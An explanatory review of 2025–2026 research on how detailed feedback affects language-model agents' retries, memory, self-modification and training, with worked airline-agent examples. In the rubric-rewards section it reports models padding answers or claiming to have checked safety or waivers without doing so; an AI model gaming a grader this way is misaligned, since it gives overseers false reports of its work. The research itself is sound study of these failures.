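In *Learning on the Job* (Tablan, Taylor and Bernhem, 2026), an agent wrote one rule after each banking task, in the form "when this situation arises, do this", and searched these rules during later tasks. A language model played the customer, and a program gave the feedback, so the feedback was never wrong. The agent attempted each of 97 tasks four times. Mistral Large solved 6.4% of attempts without memory, 10.3% when it learned only whether it had succeeded, and 17.0% when it also received the correct actions after a failure. With the correct actions, Claude Sonnet 5 improved from 24.8% to 39.7%.

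The agents improved at tasks they had already seen. On a first attempt, when the memory held lessons only from other tasks, they did about as well as without memory. Tablan and colleagues suggest that each task in this benchmark depends on its own rule, so there was little to carry over. However, Claude Sonnet 5 succeeded on 31.4% of attempts using rules that Mistral Large had written, which suggests that the written conditions were clear enough for another model to apply. The researchers work for the company that makes the memory system.

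Good rules can still cause errors when applied to cases that only look similar. Without memory, Mistral Large solved 13 of the tasks at least once. With the memory built from correct actions, it solved only 10 of those 13, although chance could explain a loss that small.

The system in *Distilling Feedback into Memory-as-a-Tool* (Gallego, 2026) stores lessons from an LLM judge's critiques in text files, and the agent reads the file names to decide which to open. On a mixed series of 12 writing tasks, Claude Sonnet 4.5 scored 0.78 with this memory and 0.52 without memory or feedback. The comparison is small, and the agent without feedback had no way to learn the judge's unusual standards.

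One of those files shows how a single correction can become too broad. After a review scored 0 out of 10 for being too conventional, the agent wrote itself the instruction "Do NOT write traditional reviews." Gallego had told the agent to aim for general lessons, and that instruction raised its scores within the benchmark. A user who later wanted an ordinary review would have to find and edit the file, which is possible when the memory is plain text.

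## Does more specific feedback produce better repairs?

More specific feedback usually produces better repairs, if a repair means fixing the mistake that the feedback is about. Models fixed more mistakes when told what was wrong than when told only that something was wrong. They did best when the feedback contained a fix or a list of valid options. But some models did just as well by starting again with no feedback, and fixing one failure often left an agent no better at new tasks.

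### Fifty text games

A program gave all the feedback in the text-game experiment by Ray and Goyal. They generated 50 games, each with three rooms, four objects and a goal two steps away. A model wrote a plan of up to four commands, and the program ran it from the start of the game. If the plan contained an impossible command, the model received feedback and wrote a new plan. It had four attempts at each game.

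In the game with the chest, the full plan was to go east, open the chest and take a spork. The second command failed because the chest was already open. The table shows the four versions of the feedback and the share of games that two small models solved with each.

| Feedback | What the model learned in the chest game | Qwen2.5-Coder 14B | Llama 3.1 8B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Error message only | Command 1 was not admissible (the count starts at 0) | 28% | 16% |
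| Location and rejected command, in labelled fields | The faulty command was "open chest" | 36% | 18% |
| Location, rejected command and valid alternatives, in prose | 12 commands that would work at that point | 70% | 58% |
| The same information, in labelled fields | The same 12 commands | 72% | 58% |

The 12 commands included taking the spork from the chest. The model's next plan was to go east, examine the chest and take the spork from it, which won the game.

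The valid alternatives produced almost all of the improvement. Putting them in labelled fields made no clear difference to success, so people probably lose little by writing a plain sentence instead of filling in a form. Qwen did make fewer attempts over the 50 games with the fields (130) than with prose (147).

The plain error message already gave the number of the faulty command, and each retry included the rejected plan, so the model could look the command up. The second version of the feedback added almost no new information, so the small effect of adding the location doesn't show that locating a mistake is useless.

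When the alternatives were given in prose, Qwen failed 15 games, but only two of those ended with an impossible command. An airline's booking tool could likewise reject an unknown flight number and list Saturday's flights, though the agent might still pick one the customer doesn't want.

Extra attempts did not make up for vague feedback. In a test on 15 of the games, the models given only the error message solved no more games with eight attempts than with four.

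Detailed feedback also can't help if the checker misses the mistake. On 15 programming tasks, all of Qwen's first answers passed the one test the checker used, but one of them failed the hidden tests. The checker found no error in that answer, so none of the four versions of the feedback could help fix it.

A concrete example of an error can help a model correct it, even without a suggested fix. In *Neurosymbolic Auditing of Natural-Language Software Requirements* (2026), a program checked a model's answers about the actions that a machine must take. The model's final accuracy was 55.4% without feedback and 58.5% when the program only rejected wrong answers. It rose to 80.0% when the program named the violated requirement, and to 98.5% when the program also described a situation in which the answer would violate it. The three levels of specificity don't distinguish between these last two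 kinds of feedback, because both describe a problem without giving a fix, yet their accuracy differed by 18.5 percentage points.

### Three levels of feedback on corrupted answers

Don-Yehiya and colleagues tested all three levels directly. They took 500 difficult questions, such as programming problems and logic puzzles, with answers from OpenAI's o3 model. Gemini 3 Flash then made four faulty versions of each answer by reversing a cause and its effect, removing an essential detail, swapping a key name or number, or reversing a logical condition. In one example, removing a condition turned a command to delete inactive accounts from a database into a command to delete every account.

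Gemini also wrote three comments on each fault in the style of a hurried user. For a missing line of code, the comment giving the fix might be "You forgot to import json", the one describing the problem "Seems like a step is missing", and the one giving a verdict "Doesn't work."

Two models then revised the faulty answers, using either one of these comments or only a general request to improve them. A stronger model, Gemini 3.1 Pro, judged whether each revision had fixed the planted error.

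| Feedback | Gemini 3 Flash fixed the error | Qwen3 8B fixed the error |
|---|---|---|
| None | 86.3% | 49.2% |
| Verdict | 89.7% | 59.5% |
| Problem | 92.8% | 65.9% |
| Fix | 95.6% | 80.8% |

The small model's figures above appear in two of the paper's tables, but its text gives 77.9% with a fix and 42.7% without feedback.

Qwen, the small model, gained far more percentage points from a fix than Gemini did, but Gemini had little room to improve because it found most of the errors by itself. The benefit was similar as a share of the errors that each model would otherwise have left in place. A fix removed about 68% of Gemini's remaining errors and 62% of Qwen's, while a bare verdict removed about a quarter of Gemini's and a fifth of Qwen's.

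The figures for verdicts and problems are each based on 400 answers, compared with 2,000 for fixes. Gemini also repaired errors it had planted itself, which may have made them easier to spot. The judge's decisions were fairly reliable, agreeing well with a human check of about 100 revisions (a kappa of 0.81).

*Feedback Friction* (Jiang, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) also found that explanations helped. Models had up to ten attempts at each question, and GPT-4.1 mini, which could see the correct answer, explained each mistake without revealing the answer. On competition mathematics, Llama 4 Scout's accuracy was 33 percentage points higher with these explanations than when it was told only that its answer was wrong. On difficult science questions, it was 13 points higher. But every model tested, including Claude 3.7 Sonnet, got some questions wrong even after clear and accurate explanations.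 Newer models may make better use of them.

### Is feedback from real users too noisy?

Real complaints are less tidy than planted ones, and researchers disagree about how useful they are. In *User Feedback in Human-LLM Dialogues*, GPT-4o-mini wrote two new answers to each request that had led to a complaint, one after seeing the old answer and the complaint, and the other after seeing only the original request.

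A scoring model then compared the two. The answer that used the complaint won 48% of the time when the scoring model was also given the complaint, and only 19% when it wasn't. Training small models on answers that used complaints also gave mixed results. Praise could be misleading, because some users praised a model for going along with a harmful request.

The researchers concluded that user feedback is a noisy signal, but their comparison changed two things at once. The model that saw the complaint also saw a poor answer, usually from a weaker model, and may have kept some of that answer's faults, so the 48% doesn't measure the value of the complaint alone.

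Don-Yehiya and colleagues avoided this problem by showing the old answer in both conditions. They used 1,000 cases of real feedback, after a model had removed complaints that depended on personal taste or circumstances. Gemini resolved the issue in 70% of cases without the complaint and 89% with it. Qwen's rate rose from 26% to 53%.

These gains are less certain than those on planted errors. The judge's decisions on real complaints agreed poorly with a human annotator's (a kappa of 0.24). The judge also checked whether the revision did what the user asked, so a model could score well by obeying a user who was wrong.

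A single message can also contain several requests that call for different treatment. Li, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Different Feedback, Different Updates*, therefore split each message into parts and sort them by their relation to the original task. If V is the set of all answers that fully meet the original request, the rules are roughly:

- Fix: every answer in V has the property that the user mentions.
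- Spec: some answers in V have the property and others don't.
- Null: the comment is unclear, conflicts with the request or asks for something else.

Suppose a customer writes to the airline, "The fee is wrong, a table would be easier to read, and can I bring my dog?" The comment on the fee is a Fix, because no acceptable answer could contain a wrong fee. The question about the dog is Null. The comment on the table is a Spec if the customer is mentioning it for the first time, but a Fix if the original request asked for one, so a format correction can be a preference in one conversation and a requirement in another.

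The two studies also measure different things. Don-Yehiya and colleagues mainly measured whether a revision dealt with the complaint, while the earlier study measured the overall quality of the answer. Neither study had people choose between answers on a large scale. Don-Yehiya and colleagues tried this with a small sample, but the answers were so long and technical that people found them very hard to compare.

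### Why LLM judges often prefer the unrepaired answer

Don-Yehiya and colleagues also asked an LLM judge which revision was better overall. For Gemini's revisions of the corrupted answers, the judge preferred the version made without feedback 37.8% of the time, preferred the version made with feedback 27.2% of the time, and called the rest ties. This preference could be reasonable, since both versions might have fixed the error and the one made without feedback might read better.

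The researchers therefore looked only at cases in which the revision made with feedback had fixed the problem and the other had not.

| Answers and model that revised them | Cases | Judge chose the repaired answer |
|---|---|---|
| Corrupted answers, Gemini 3 Flash | 205 | 54.6% |
| Corrupted answers, Qwen3 8B | 574 | 80.8% |
| Real complaints, Gemini 3 Flash | 215 | 34.0% |
| Real complaints, Qwen3 8B | 274 | 54.0% |

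One explanation is that models struggle to judge errors that they can't find by themselves. In a test of this, Gemini 3 Flash judged pairs of Qwen's revisions, only one of which had fixed the error. Gemini chose the right revision 87.7% of the time when it could fix the same error without feedback, and 72.2% when it needed feedback.

Style also biases the judge. Revisions made without feedback contained more changes to tone, length and layout, while those made with feedback contained more changes to content. In one test, Gemini revised answers that it had polished once without fixing the error. The judge preferred a second general polish to a revision that used the feedback by 57% to 29%. Even when only the revision with feedback had fixed the error, the judge chose it in just 34% of cases.

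In a simpler test, the judge chose o3's original answers over almost identical versions with planted errors at least 96% of the time. It probably missed the errors when comparing two full revisions because the revisions differed in many other ways.

Real complaints pose a further difficulty because the judge saw the conversation up to the request but not the complaint. It couldn't know about anything the user had left out of the request. The 34% in the table is also uncertain because it relies on the automatic decisions about real complaints, which agreed poorly with a human annotator's.

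A developer can avoid much of this bias by checking the corrected point separately from overall quality. For the airline agent, a program could first check that the fee is $0. A judge could then compare the style of the replies that pass.

### Does the feedback have to match the mistake?

A model that receives feedback also gets another attempt, and often some general advice. To find out how much the specific information adds, researchers have to compare specific feedback with a retry without feedback and with feedback about a different mistake.

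Aphale and Singh (2026) made both comparisons in *Rethinking Self-Repair in Code-as-Policy Agents*. Qwen2.5-Coder 7B wrote programs for a simulated robot arm that had to lift or stack cubes. When a program failed, software gave the failure one of 14 labels and added fixed advice for that label to the next attempt. For example, if the arm had grasped a cube but not lifted it, the advice was to call the lift function after the grasp. The model had up to five retries for each of 252 failures.

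| Advice on each retry | Failures recovered |
|---|---|
| None | 68.3% |
| Advice that matches the failure's label | 85.3% |
| Advice from failures with a different label | 86.1% |
| The same advice for every failure on that task | 86.1% |

The advice helped, but there is no sign that it had to match the failure. The study can't rule out that matching made a difference of about six points in either direction. Much of the advice was probably useful for any attempt at these tasks, since a robot must always grasp a cube before lifting it. In a separate test, putting the advice in the prompt from the first attempt worked about as well as adding it after a failure.

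Advice that doesn't suit the task can make repairs less successful. The standard advice was to grasp an object at its centre, but one task required the arm to hold a nut by its rim. On that task, the model recovered from 82.5% of failures with the advice and 97.5% without it.

*Repair, Retry, and the Cost of Hindsight* (Li and Li, 2026) reports a similar test on mathematical proofs in Lean, a language in which a program can check every step. The table shows how many problems each model solved within four attempts.

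| What the model received | Qwen3.6 27B (167 problems) | DeepSeek-Prover-V2 7B (137 problems) |
|---|---|---|
| An instruction to write a correct proof | 45 | 34 |
| Its own failed proof | 18 | 14 |
| Its failed proof and the right error message | 40 | 12 |
| Its failed proof and another problem's error message (two versions) | 26 and 27 | 16 and 12 |
| The right error message without the failed proof | 41 | 30 |

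Each model was much less successful when it saw its own failed proof, partly because it copied the proof. Gumaan found a similar effect in small agents that repeated failed tool calls. Qwen recovered most of its lost success when it also saw the proof's own error message, but much less when the message came from another problem. Specific feedback therefore helped Qwen repair a proof it had been shown, mainly when the message pointed out outdated Lean syntax. But none of the feedback worked clearly better than starting again, and DeepSeek-Prover gained nothing from the error message.

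*Falsification, Not Exposure* (İşcan, 2026) reports that small programming models likewise did no better with feedback than with a fresh start. Of 290 cases in which a model's first eight attempts had all failed, the models solved 26 when they saw their failed code with facts from running it, and 26 when they started afresh. They solved only eight when they saw the failed code alone, and 11 when generic bullet points replaced the facts.

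These results suggest that including the rejected plan in each retry of the text-game experiment may itself have held the models back. Ray and Goyal did not test retries without the plan, so they cannot rule out that some of the large gain from valid alternatives came from undoing that harm.

### Repairing one failure and improving the agent

A developer usually wants a lasting change to an agent's instructions or code that helps with later tasks, not only a better second attempt. *Does Failure Feedback Direct Agent Self-Modification?* (Rong He, 2026) uses three measures to separate the effects of such a change. Each task scores 1 if the revised agent succeeds and 0 if it fails.

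directedness = score on the failure that prompted the change − average score on the agent's other failures

spread = average score on other failures in the same category − average score on failures in other categories

net score change = (failures repaired − correct answers broken) ÷ all tasks

Suppose the airline's agent fails 20 of 100 test tasks. A developer shows a model one of the failures, in which the agent ignored a waiver, and the model rewrites the agent's instructions. The new agent passes that task and four of the other 19, so directedness is 1 − 4/19, or about 0.79. Five of the 19 also involved waivers, and the new agent passes three of those but only one of the other 14, so spread is 3/5 − 1/14, or about 0.53. But the new agent also fails seven tasks that the old one passed. The net score change is (5 − 7)/100, so the agent scores two percentage points lower even though the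 change did what the developer wanted.

He's analysis began with public logs from the Darwin Gödel Machine, a system in which coding agents rewrite agent code, including their own. The system usually picks one of an agent's failed tasks at random. A reasoning model reads the record of the failure, including hidden test results, and proposes an improvement. A coding agent then implements it.

Across 145 of these modifications, the new agent solved the task that had prompted the change 12 times (8.3%), compared with an expected 16.4 if the choice of task had made no difference. The success rate on the agents' other failures was 11.6%, a difference small enough to be due to chance. A sample this size would probably have revealed an advantage of eight percentage points or more for the chosen task.

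The system's design may explain this result. The reasoning model had instructions to propose something general, and the coding agent never saw the failure. In one run, three different failures led to the same proposal to let agents edit a range of lines without rewriting the whole file.

The best agent still reached 50% on a programming benchmark. In a simulation by He, the changes had no average benefit, but the system kept building on the agents that happened to do well, and the best agent typically reached 51%. A rising score therefore doesn't show that feedback is making the changes better.

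Melcer, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Textual Gradients are a Flawed Metaphor for Automatic Prompt Optimization*, reached a similar conclusion about prompts. They had a model improve a prompt using feedback on its answers, but sometimes deliberately based that feedback on an incorrect answer key. The resulting prompts did not do significantly worse on any of three benchmarks. The researchers think most of the benefit came from general advice, such as reasoning step by step. Their tests could have missed small differences.

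### When the exact failure helps

In He's controlled experiments, small models revised their instructions after seeing a failed question, their own response to it and the correct answer. The correct answers came from benchmarks, so the feedback was accurate and quite specific.

The main experiment kept the target question the same and changed which failure the model saw before revising. The table shows how often the revised agent got the target right. The first figure in each cell is for rewriting all the instructions, and the second is for editing one preselected part.

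| Failure that the model saw | Qwen3 4B | Phi-4-mini | Agent that uses tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| The target itself | 60% / 69% | 28% / 35% | 15% / 56% |
| Another failure in the same category | 47% / 41% | 18% / 32% | 18% / 54% |
| A failure in another category | 26% / 31% | 26% / 29% | 6% / 17% |

Showing the exact failure rather than another from the same category raised Qwen's success rate by 20 percentage points, averaged over both ways of editing. The gain for Phi was 6.7 points and not significant. There was no gain for the agent that used tools.

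The tool-using agent answered questions about a shop by writing short programs, and its failures in each category often had a common cause. For example, it got many questions of the same type wrong because it compared prices in dollars with prices in cents, and any one of those failures could reveal the mistake. Qwen failed on reasoning questions about subjects such as dates and causes, where it could get two questions in the same category wrong for unrelated reasons.

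A category is therefore a good guide to repair when its failures share a cause, but its name alone may be of little use. In an earlier experiment, six revisions were based only on a statement that the agent was weak in one category. The revised agents fixed 11.5% of the failures in that category and 22.0% of the others, and their overall scores fell by 38 points on average. Six cases are very few, but they suggest that developers should store an example with the label.

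The feedback category was more useful for choosing where to edit. In one experiment, Qwen's instructions included a deliberately bad rule to round arithmetic results to the nearest ten. When Qwen saw a failure from another category and could rewrite all its instructions, it fixed only 8% of the new questions that the rule had made it get wrong. When it saw the same kind of failure but could edit only the arithmetic instructions, it fixed 65%. However, the same restriction made Phi turn more correct answers into wrong ones.

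These categories were subjects such as arithmetic and dates, or types of question about the shop. Categories based on the kind of correction, such as tone or tool use, might behave differently.

### Why the repairs didn't carry over

In the main experiment, Qwen's score on held-out questions rose by 1.0 to 1.9 points, whichever failure it was shown. Showing it the exact failure made a large difference on the target but almost none on new questions.

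Many of the repairs were too narrow to help with other questions. After getting one question about causes wrong, Qwen added a rule that no single agent caused an outcome if the outcome required several agents together. In another case, Qwen copied the answer to the failed question into its general instructions.

Revisions also broke things that had worked. In the earlier experiment, Qwen started with three lines of sensible instructions and got 143 of 180 questions right. When it revised them after seeing a failure, the new agent fixed that failure 52% of the time and the others 27% of the time. On average it repaired about 10 of its 37 failures but broke about 44 correct answers:

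(10 − 44) ÷ 180 ≈ −0.19

The score fell by 19 points even though the feedback had steered the repairs towards the right question. More than half of the broken answers failed because they were too long, used the wrong format or had no final answer line. In correcting content or reasoning, most revisions had rewritten the line that kept answers short and in the required format.

In the main experiment, He kept the format rules where the model couldn't edit them, and the damage was much smaller. The sensible instructions still did not improve, and scores on new questions fell by 0.2 to 1.0 points. The gains came from the agents that had a planted bad rule or made repeated mistakes with tools. When the tool-using agent could edit only the faulty part, its score on new questions rose by about 11 points, whether it had seen the target or another failure from the same category.

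Even a model that sees the right answer can misdiagnose the shared cause of its errors. Another planted rule required Qwen to write counts in words, so it answered "five" where the benchmark expected "5". In six of 12 cases, Qwen diagnosed the error as a failure to follow the rule. None of the 12 revisions fixed the problem, and two stated the bad rule more firmly.

Repairing a shared cause seems to be the best way to improve performance on new tasks, but the experiments don't prove it. The agents with planted faults also started with lower scores, so they had more room to improve.

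### Comparing the three experiments

The experiments by Ray and Goyal and by Don-Yehiya and colleagues varied how much information the feedback contained before a model retried the same task. He's main experiment gave the same amount of detail for each failure and varied whether it was the right failure. The 20-point gain for Qwen is therefore stronger evidence for relevant feedback than for detailed feedback.

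The size of the gains also depended on how well the models did without help. Gemini fixed 86% of the planted errors without feedback, so comments could have added at most 14 percentage points. The models in the text games solved few games without the list of valid commands, which left much more room for improvement. A developer with a strong model may gain less from detailed comments on mistakes the model can find itself than from facts it cannot know, such as a waiver the airline announced this morning.

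Only Don-Yehiya and colleagues used comments from real users. A program wrote the feedback in the text games, and benchmarks supplied the correct answers in the experiments by He. The program and the benchmarks were almost always right. A person who gives a detailed but mistaken fix could easily do more harm than one who only says that the answer is wrong, but none of the three studies tested this.

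## Does training on detailed feedback beat training on scores or corrected actions?

Training on detailed feedback has usually beaten training on a single score or on corrected actions, though often by only a few percentage points. The best evidence on agents comes from a 2026 experiment in which models learned more from explanations of their mistakes than from the correct actions alone. Another model wrote those explanations while it could see the correct answers, and its explanations were less useful when it could not.

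### A separate score for each kind of error

Developers often train language models with reinforcement learning from human feedback. People compare pairs of answers, a reward model learns to predict their choices, and the language model then learns to write answers that the reward model scores highly. A low score for a whole answer, like a thumbs-down, doesn't show what was wrong with it.

Wu, Hu and colleagues (2023), in *Fine-Grained Human Feedback Gives Better Rewards for Language Model Training*, trained three reward models instead, one for each category of error. Crowd workers marked the faulty passages in a small model's answers to general-knowledge questions. From these marks, the first reward model learned to judge each part of a sentence for irrelevance, repetition or incoherence. The second judged each sentence for false or unsupported facts, and the third judged the whole answer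 for missing information. The combined reward for each token t is:

reward at t = Σₖ wₖ × Rₖ(segment ending at t) − β × log(p_new ÷ p_original)

Here k runs over the categories, Rₖ is each category's score and wₖ is the weight the developer gives it. A category contributes only where one of its segments ends. The last term compares the token's probability under the model in training with its probability under the original model, to discourage the model from drifting into unnatural text.

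Suppose an airline agent writes "The change fee is $75. The Saturday flight leaves at nine." Relevance has a weight of 0.3 and facts a weight of 0.5, as in the study, and each sentence scores +1 or −1 in each category. Leaving out the last term, the rewards are:

- First sentence (relevant but false): 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × (−1) = −0.2
- Second sentence (relevant and true): 0.3 × 1 + 0.5 × 1 = 0.8

The sentence with the wrong fee gets the penalty. If the developer doubled the weight on relevance to 0.6, the same false sentence would get +0.1.

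The same workers also judged pairs of answers, and Wu and colleagues trained a single preference reward model on their choices. Judging pairs and giving category-based feedback each took about six minutes per question. On 200 test questions, the workers rated the answers from category-based training better overall than those from preference training 30.5% of the time and worse 24.5% of the time, and the rest were ties. The gap of 61 wins to 49 could easily be chance. The difference in completeness was clearer, with category-based training winning 19.5% of the time and losing 9.5%. Only preference training made the answers less relevant than they were before training.

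One reason may be that narrow questions are easier to judge. The reward model for completeness matched human judgments on 70.9% of pairs, while the preference model matched them on 57.2%.

This comparison changed both the categories and where in the text the rewards were given. A second experiment, on toxic language, changed only where they were given, because it had one category and used the same toxicity detector throughout. Training with a score after every sentence reduced the average toxicity score to 0.081, compared with 0.130 when the detector scored only the finished text and 0.192 without training. Some of the benefit of detailed feedback therefore comes from showing where the problem is, even without saying what kind of problem it is.

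The categories do let a developer control the result. The table shows the scores Wu and colleagues got from their own reward models when they changed only the weight on relevance.

| Weight on relevance | Sentence parts without a relevance error | Sentences without a factual error | Completeness score |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 63.7% | 76.0% | −0.231 |
| 0.3 | 51.3% | 81.6% | 0.139 |
| 0.2 | 42.5% | 86.0% | 0.241 |

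Answers were about a third shorter with the highest weight than with the lowest. The shorter answers kept to the question but left out information and contained more factual errors, partly because the model drew less on its source passages. Correcting one kind of error can therefore make another more common, and somebody has to decide which matters more.

### Training on written comments

A score for each category still doesn't explain what is wrong with a sentence. Scheurer, Campos and colleagues (2022), in *Training Language Models with Language Feedback*, trained a model on written comments in three steps:

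1. A person comments on a model's summary of a Reddit post, and a model writes several revisions using the comment.
2. A program picks the revision that best matches the comment.
3. The developers fine-tune a model (train it further on examples) to produce the chosen revision from the post alone.

After the third step, the model no longer needs a comment. When it was trained using only 100 comments, which the researchers wrote themselves, people preferred its summaries to those of Reddit users about 51% of the time.

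*Training Language Models with Language Feedback at Scale* (Scheurer, Campos and colleagues, 2023) reported less favourable results from a larger test. Paid annotators wrote 5,000 comments, each on a summary's most important shortcoming. They also wrote their own summaries, which were much better than the Reddit users' and so harder to beat.

| Method | Preferred to the annotators' summaries |
|---|---|
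| Model that wrote the first drafts | 22.5% |
| Fine-tuning on first drafts | 27.3% |
| Fine-tuning on the annotators' summaries | 28.9% |
| Fine-tuning on revisions based on comments | 31.3% |
| The same, then choosing the best of 64 summaries | 50.8% |

In the last row, a reward model trained on people's comparisons chose among the 64 summaries. The same reward model also beat every form of fine-tuning in the table when it chose among 64 summaries from the original drafting model. Comparisons alone therefore did better than comments alone, and using both worked best, but writing 64 summaries for every post takes far more computing.

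The comments improved the revisions modestly. People preferred the revision over the first draft 63.9% of the time when the model had seen a comment, and 59.4% of the time when it had only a general request to improve the summary.

More recent methods use comments to train on a model's failures as well. In *Expanding the Capabilities of Reinforcement Learning via Text Feedback* (Song, Chen and colleagues, 2026), a model attempts a task, reads a critique and tries again. One method trains it to produce the better second attempt directly from the original question, and another trains it to predict the critique. Both did better than training on scores alone in puzzles, competition mathematics and creative writing. Song and colleagues treat the earlier approach as a special case that learns only from successful revisions, and it did worse than methods that also learned from unsuccessful ones.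 *Reinforcement Learning via Self-Distillation* (2026) similarly trains a model on what it would have written after seeing an error message or a judge's comment. A judge model wrote the critiques for Song and colleagues, so people had largely stopped writing the feedback in this line of research.

### Rubrics as rewards

Separate qualities still get separate scores mainly in rubrics, which are lists of criteria that an LLM judge checks one by one or considers together. Shan and Shao (2026), in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models*, find signs of rubric-like criteria in the training of several large models, including Kimi K2, GLM-5, Qwen3 and DeepSeek-V4. GLM-5's developers, for example, list instruction following, expressiveness and consistency over long dialogues among their criteria for chat.

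Gunjal, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *Rubrics as Rewards*, give a simple formula for turning a rubric into a reward:

reward = sum of the weights of the criteria met ÷ sum of all the weights

They gave essential criteria a weight of 1.0, important ones 0.7 and optional ones 0.3. For the airline agent, stating the right fee could be essential, including a table important and apologising only once optional. A reply with the right fee, no table and five apologies would score 1.0 ÷ 2.0 = 0.5. A reply with the wrong fee, a table and one apology would also score (0.7 + 0.3) ÷ 2.0 = 0.5. Yazdani, Souri and colleagues (2026), in *Rubric Rewards from Item Response Theory*, object to adding up points because different patterns of failure can earn the same reward. Their method estimates quality from the pattern itself.

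Gunjal and colleagues trained a 7-billion-parameter model on medical questions and tested it on other medical questions. In the rubric conditions below, the judge read the criteria and gave one overall grade, which worked better than adding up points.

| What the judge used in training | Test score |
|---|---|
| No criteria | 23.9% |
| A reference answer | 31.7% |
| Model-written criteria, prepared without a reference answer | 32.0% |
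| Model-written criteria, prepared with a reference answer | 35.9% |
| Criteria written by people | 34.8% |

The test also used rubrics, which probably favoured training with rubrics. Even so, criteria based on a reference answer did better than those a model had to invent. A fixed list for all questions, with items such as "response is concise", did worse than criteria written for each question because it missed what each question required.

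Human experts had a larger role in *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains* (Bansal, Amer and colleagues, 2026). The researchers, who work for the investment company Vanguard, trained the part of an agent that rewrites search queries. Experts graded about 100 rewrites and explained their grades. The researchers turned the explanations into four criteria: a rewrite should keep the user's intent, keep names and numbers, be specific, and be well formed. An LLM judge applied these criteria throughout training.

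More detailed scores can also help because this kind of training relies on differences between several attempts at the same task. If each of G attempts succeeds with probability p, the chance that all of them get the same pass-or-fail score is:

p^G + (1 − p)^G

If a model has a 10% chance of success on each of eight attempts at a task, all eight will fail about 43% of the time, and the model would learn nothing from those tasks. Before training, Bansal and colleagues found that scores differed within only 6.5% of groups of attempts when they used a pass-or-fail score, compared with about 44% when they combined a graded search score with the experts' criteria.

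| Reward for the query writer | Questions with an answer in the top three results |
|---|---|
| None (search with the user's question) | 71.9% |
| Pass or fail | 68.0% |
| Graded search score | 71.9% |
| Graded search score and experts' criteria | 73.6–74.0% |

The graded score recovered what pass-or-fail training had lost, but only the version with the experts' criteria beat leaving the question unchanged. It gained about two points on general-knowledge questions but not on financial ones. Bansal and colleagues didn't test criteria a model wrote without the experts, so the result doesn't show how much their expertise contributed. *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (2026), another survey, describes a more encouraging study in which the benefits of training on expert-written criteria carried over to new agent benchmarks.

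Models can also learn to satisfy the wording of a criterion without meeting its purpose. Shan and Shao describe models that pad answers to make them look complete, or claim to have ensured safety without doing anything to ensure it. An airline agent trained with a criterion about waivers might learn to write "I have checked for waivers" without checking, and the judge could catch this only by reading the tool calls.

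### How a mistake becomes a training example

*Beyond Corrected Actions* (Zeng, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) directly tested whether agents learn more from an explanation of a mistake than from the corrected action. In its method, Critique-Augmented Agentic Fine-Tuning (CAFT), an agent attempts each training task 16 times. A larger model, Gemma 4 31B, then acts as the critic and judges every step.

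The critic has information that the agent never sees. For customer-service tasks, this includes the correct sequence of actions, the scoring criteria and the simulated customer's hidden instructions. When the critic finds a mistake, it writes one sentence about what was wrong and gives the exact action the agent should have taken.

For the cancelled flight in the airline example, the training example would have these parts:

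- **Context:** the conversation so far, followed by the mistaken call to the cancel tool.
- **Prompt:** a fixed message telling the agent that a coach has flagged its last action, and asking it to explain the mistake and act correctly.
- **Text to learn:** "I cancelled the reservation, but the customer asked me to move it to Saturday", followed by the right call to the change tool.

The critique is in the first person because the agent learns to write it about its own action. After training, the agent acts without a coach or a request to criticise itself, so any improvement must come from making better choices in the first place.

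The training data also includes correct steps for the agent to learn to repeat, weighted a tenth as heavily as the mistakes. When Zeng and colleagues left out the correct steps, one model's success rate on customer-service tasks fell from 60.3% to 53.2%. Weighting correct steps half as heavily as mistakes also lowered the results. A company that trained an agent only on complaints could see its performance fall because the data would lack correct steps, since users seldom confirm that a step was right.

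### Critiques and corrected actions compared

To find out which part of the example helped, the researchers trained each agent in four ways on the same runs and critic judgements.

| Training method | What the agent sees | What it learns to write after a mistake |
|---|---|---|
| Action distillation | The conversation before the mistake | The corrected action |
| Correction only | The conversation, the mistake and the coach's flag | The corrected action |
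| Critique only | The conversation, the mistake and the coach's flag | The critique |
| Full CAFT | The conversation, the mistake and the coach's flag | The critique, then the corrected action |

The customer-service tests used 60 held-out airline and retail tasks from *τ²-Bench*. The other test used 100 held-out tasks from WebShop, a simulated online shop where the agent must find and buy a product that meets every requirement in a request. The table shows the share of attempts that succeeded.

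| Tasks and model | Before training | Full CAFT | Critique only | Correction only | Action distillation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Airline and retail, Gemma 4 E2B | 24.5% | 46.6% | 42.6% | 37.0% | 35.9% |
| Airline and retail, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.4% | 52.1% | 53.2% | 49.3% | 49.7% |
| Airline and retail, Gemma 4 31B | 65.1% | 69.4% | 69.4% | 67.0% | 66.7% |
| Airline and retail, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 47.8% | 60.3% | 59.3% | 57.6% | 52.1% |
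| WebShop, Gemma 4 E2B | 43.1% | 65.3% | 60.3% | 55.9% | 54.6% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 E4B | 42.1% | 62.6% | 59.5% | 58.0% | 59.2% |
| WebShop, Gemma 4 31B | 53.1% | 61.0% | 60.4% | 57.9% | 59.6% |
| WebShop, Nemotron 3 Nano 4B | 24.3% | 58.9% | 54.8% | 37.1% | 31.6% |

Full CAFT beat action distillation in all eight settings, by an average of 8.4 percentage points. Without Nemotron's 27-point gain on WebShop, the average is 5.6 points. Gaps of a point or two mean little with so few test tasks, but CAFT is unlikely to have won in all eight settings by chance.

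Critiques alone also beat corrected actions alone in every setting, by 5.0 points on average, and adding the corrected action to the critique brought only another 2.1 points. In contrast, when models revised a single answer without training, a fix helped more than a description of the problem. The results may differ because a trained agent has to apply what it learned to new conversations. A corrected action such as "change this booking to this flight" suits one moment in one conversation, but an agent that learns from "I changed the booking before the customer had agreed" may avoid the same mistake with other bookings.

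That explanation is plausible, but the experiment doesn't prove it. Many critiques imply the fix, as in "I clicked Buy Now before selecting the requested color", so the critique-only agents learned something about the right action. Zeng and colleagues also didn't train agents on critiques of unrelated mistakes. In the earlier tests on robot programs, advice that matched the failure worked no better than advice that didn't, so some of CAFT's benefit could come from practice in stating the rules of the task.

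The critic doesn't have to be a better agent than the one it corrects. In the rows for Gemma 4 31B, the same model was both critic and agent, but as critic it had the advantage of information about what the task required. Full CAFT raised the agent's success rate by 4.3 points in customer service and 7.9 points in the shop.

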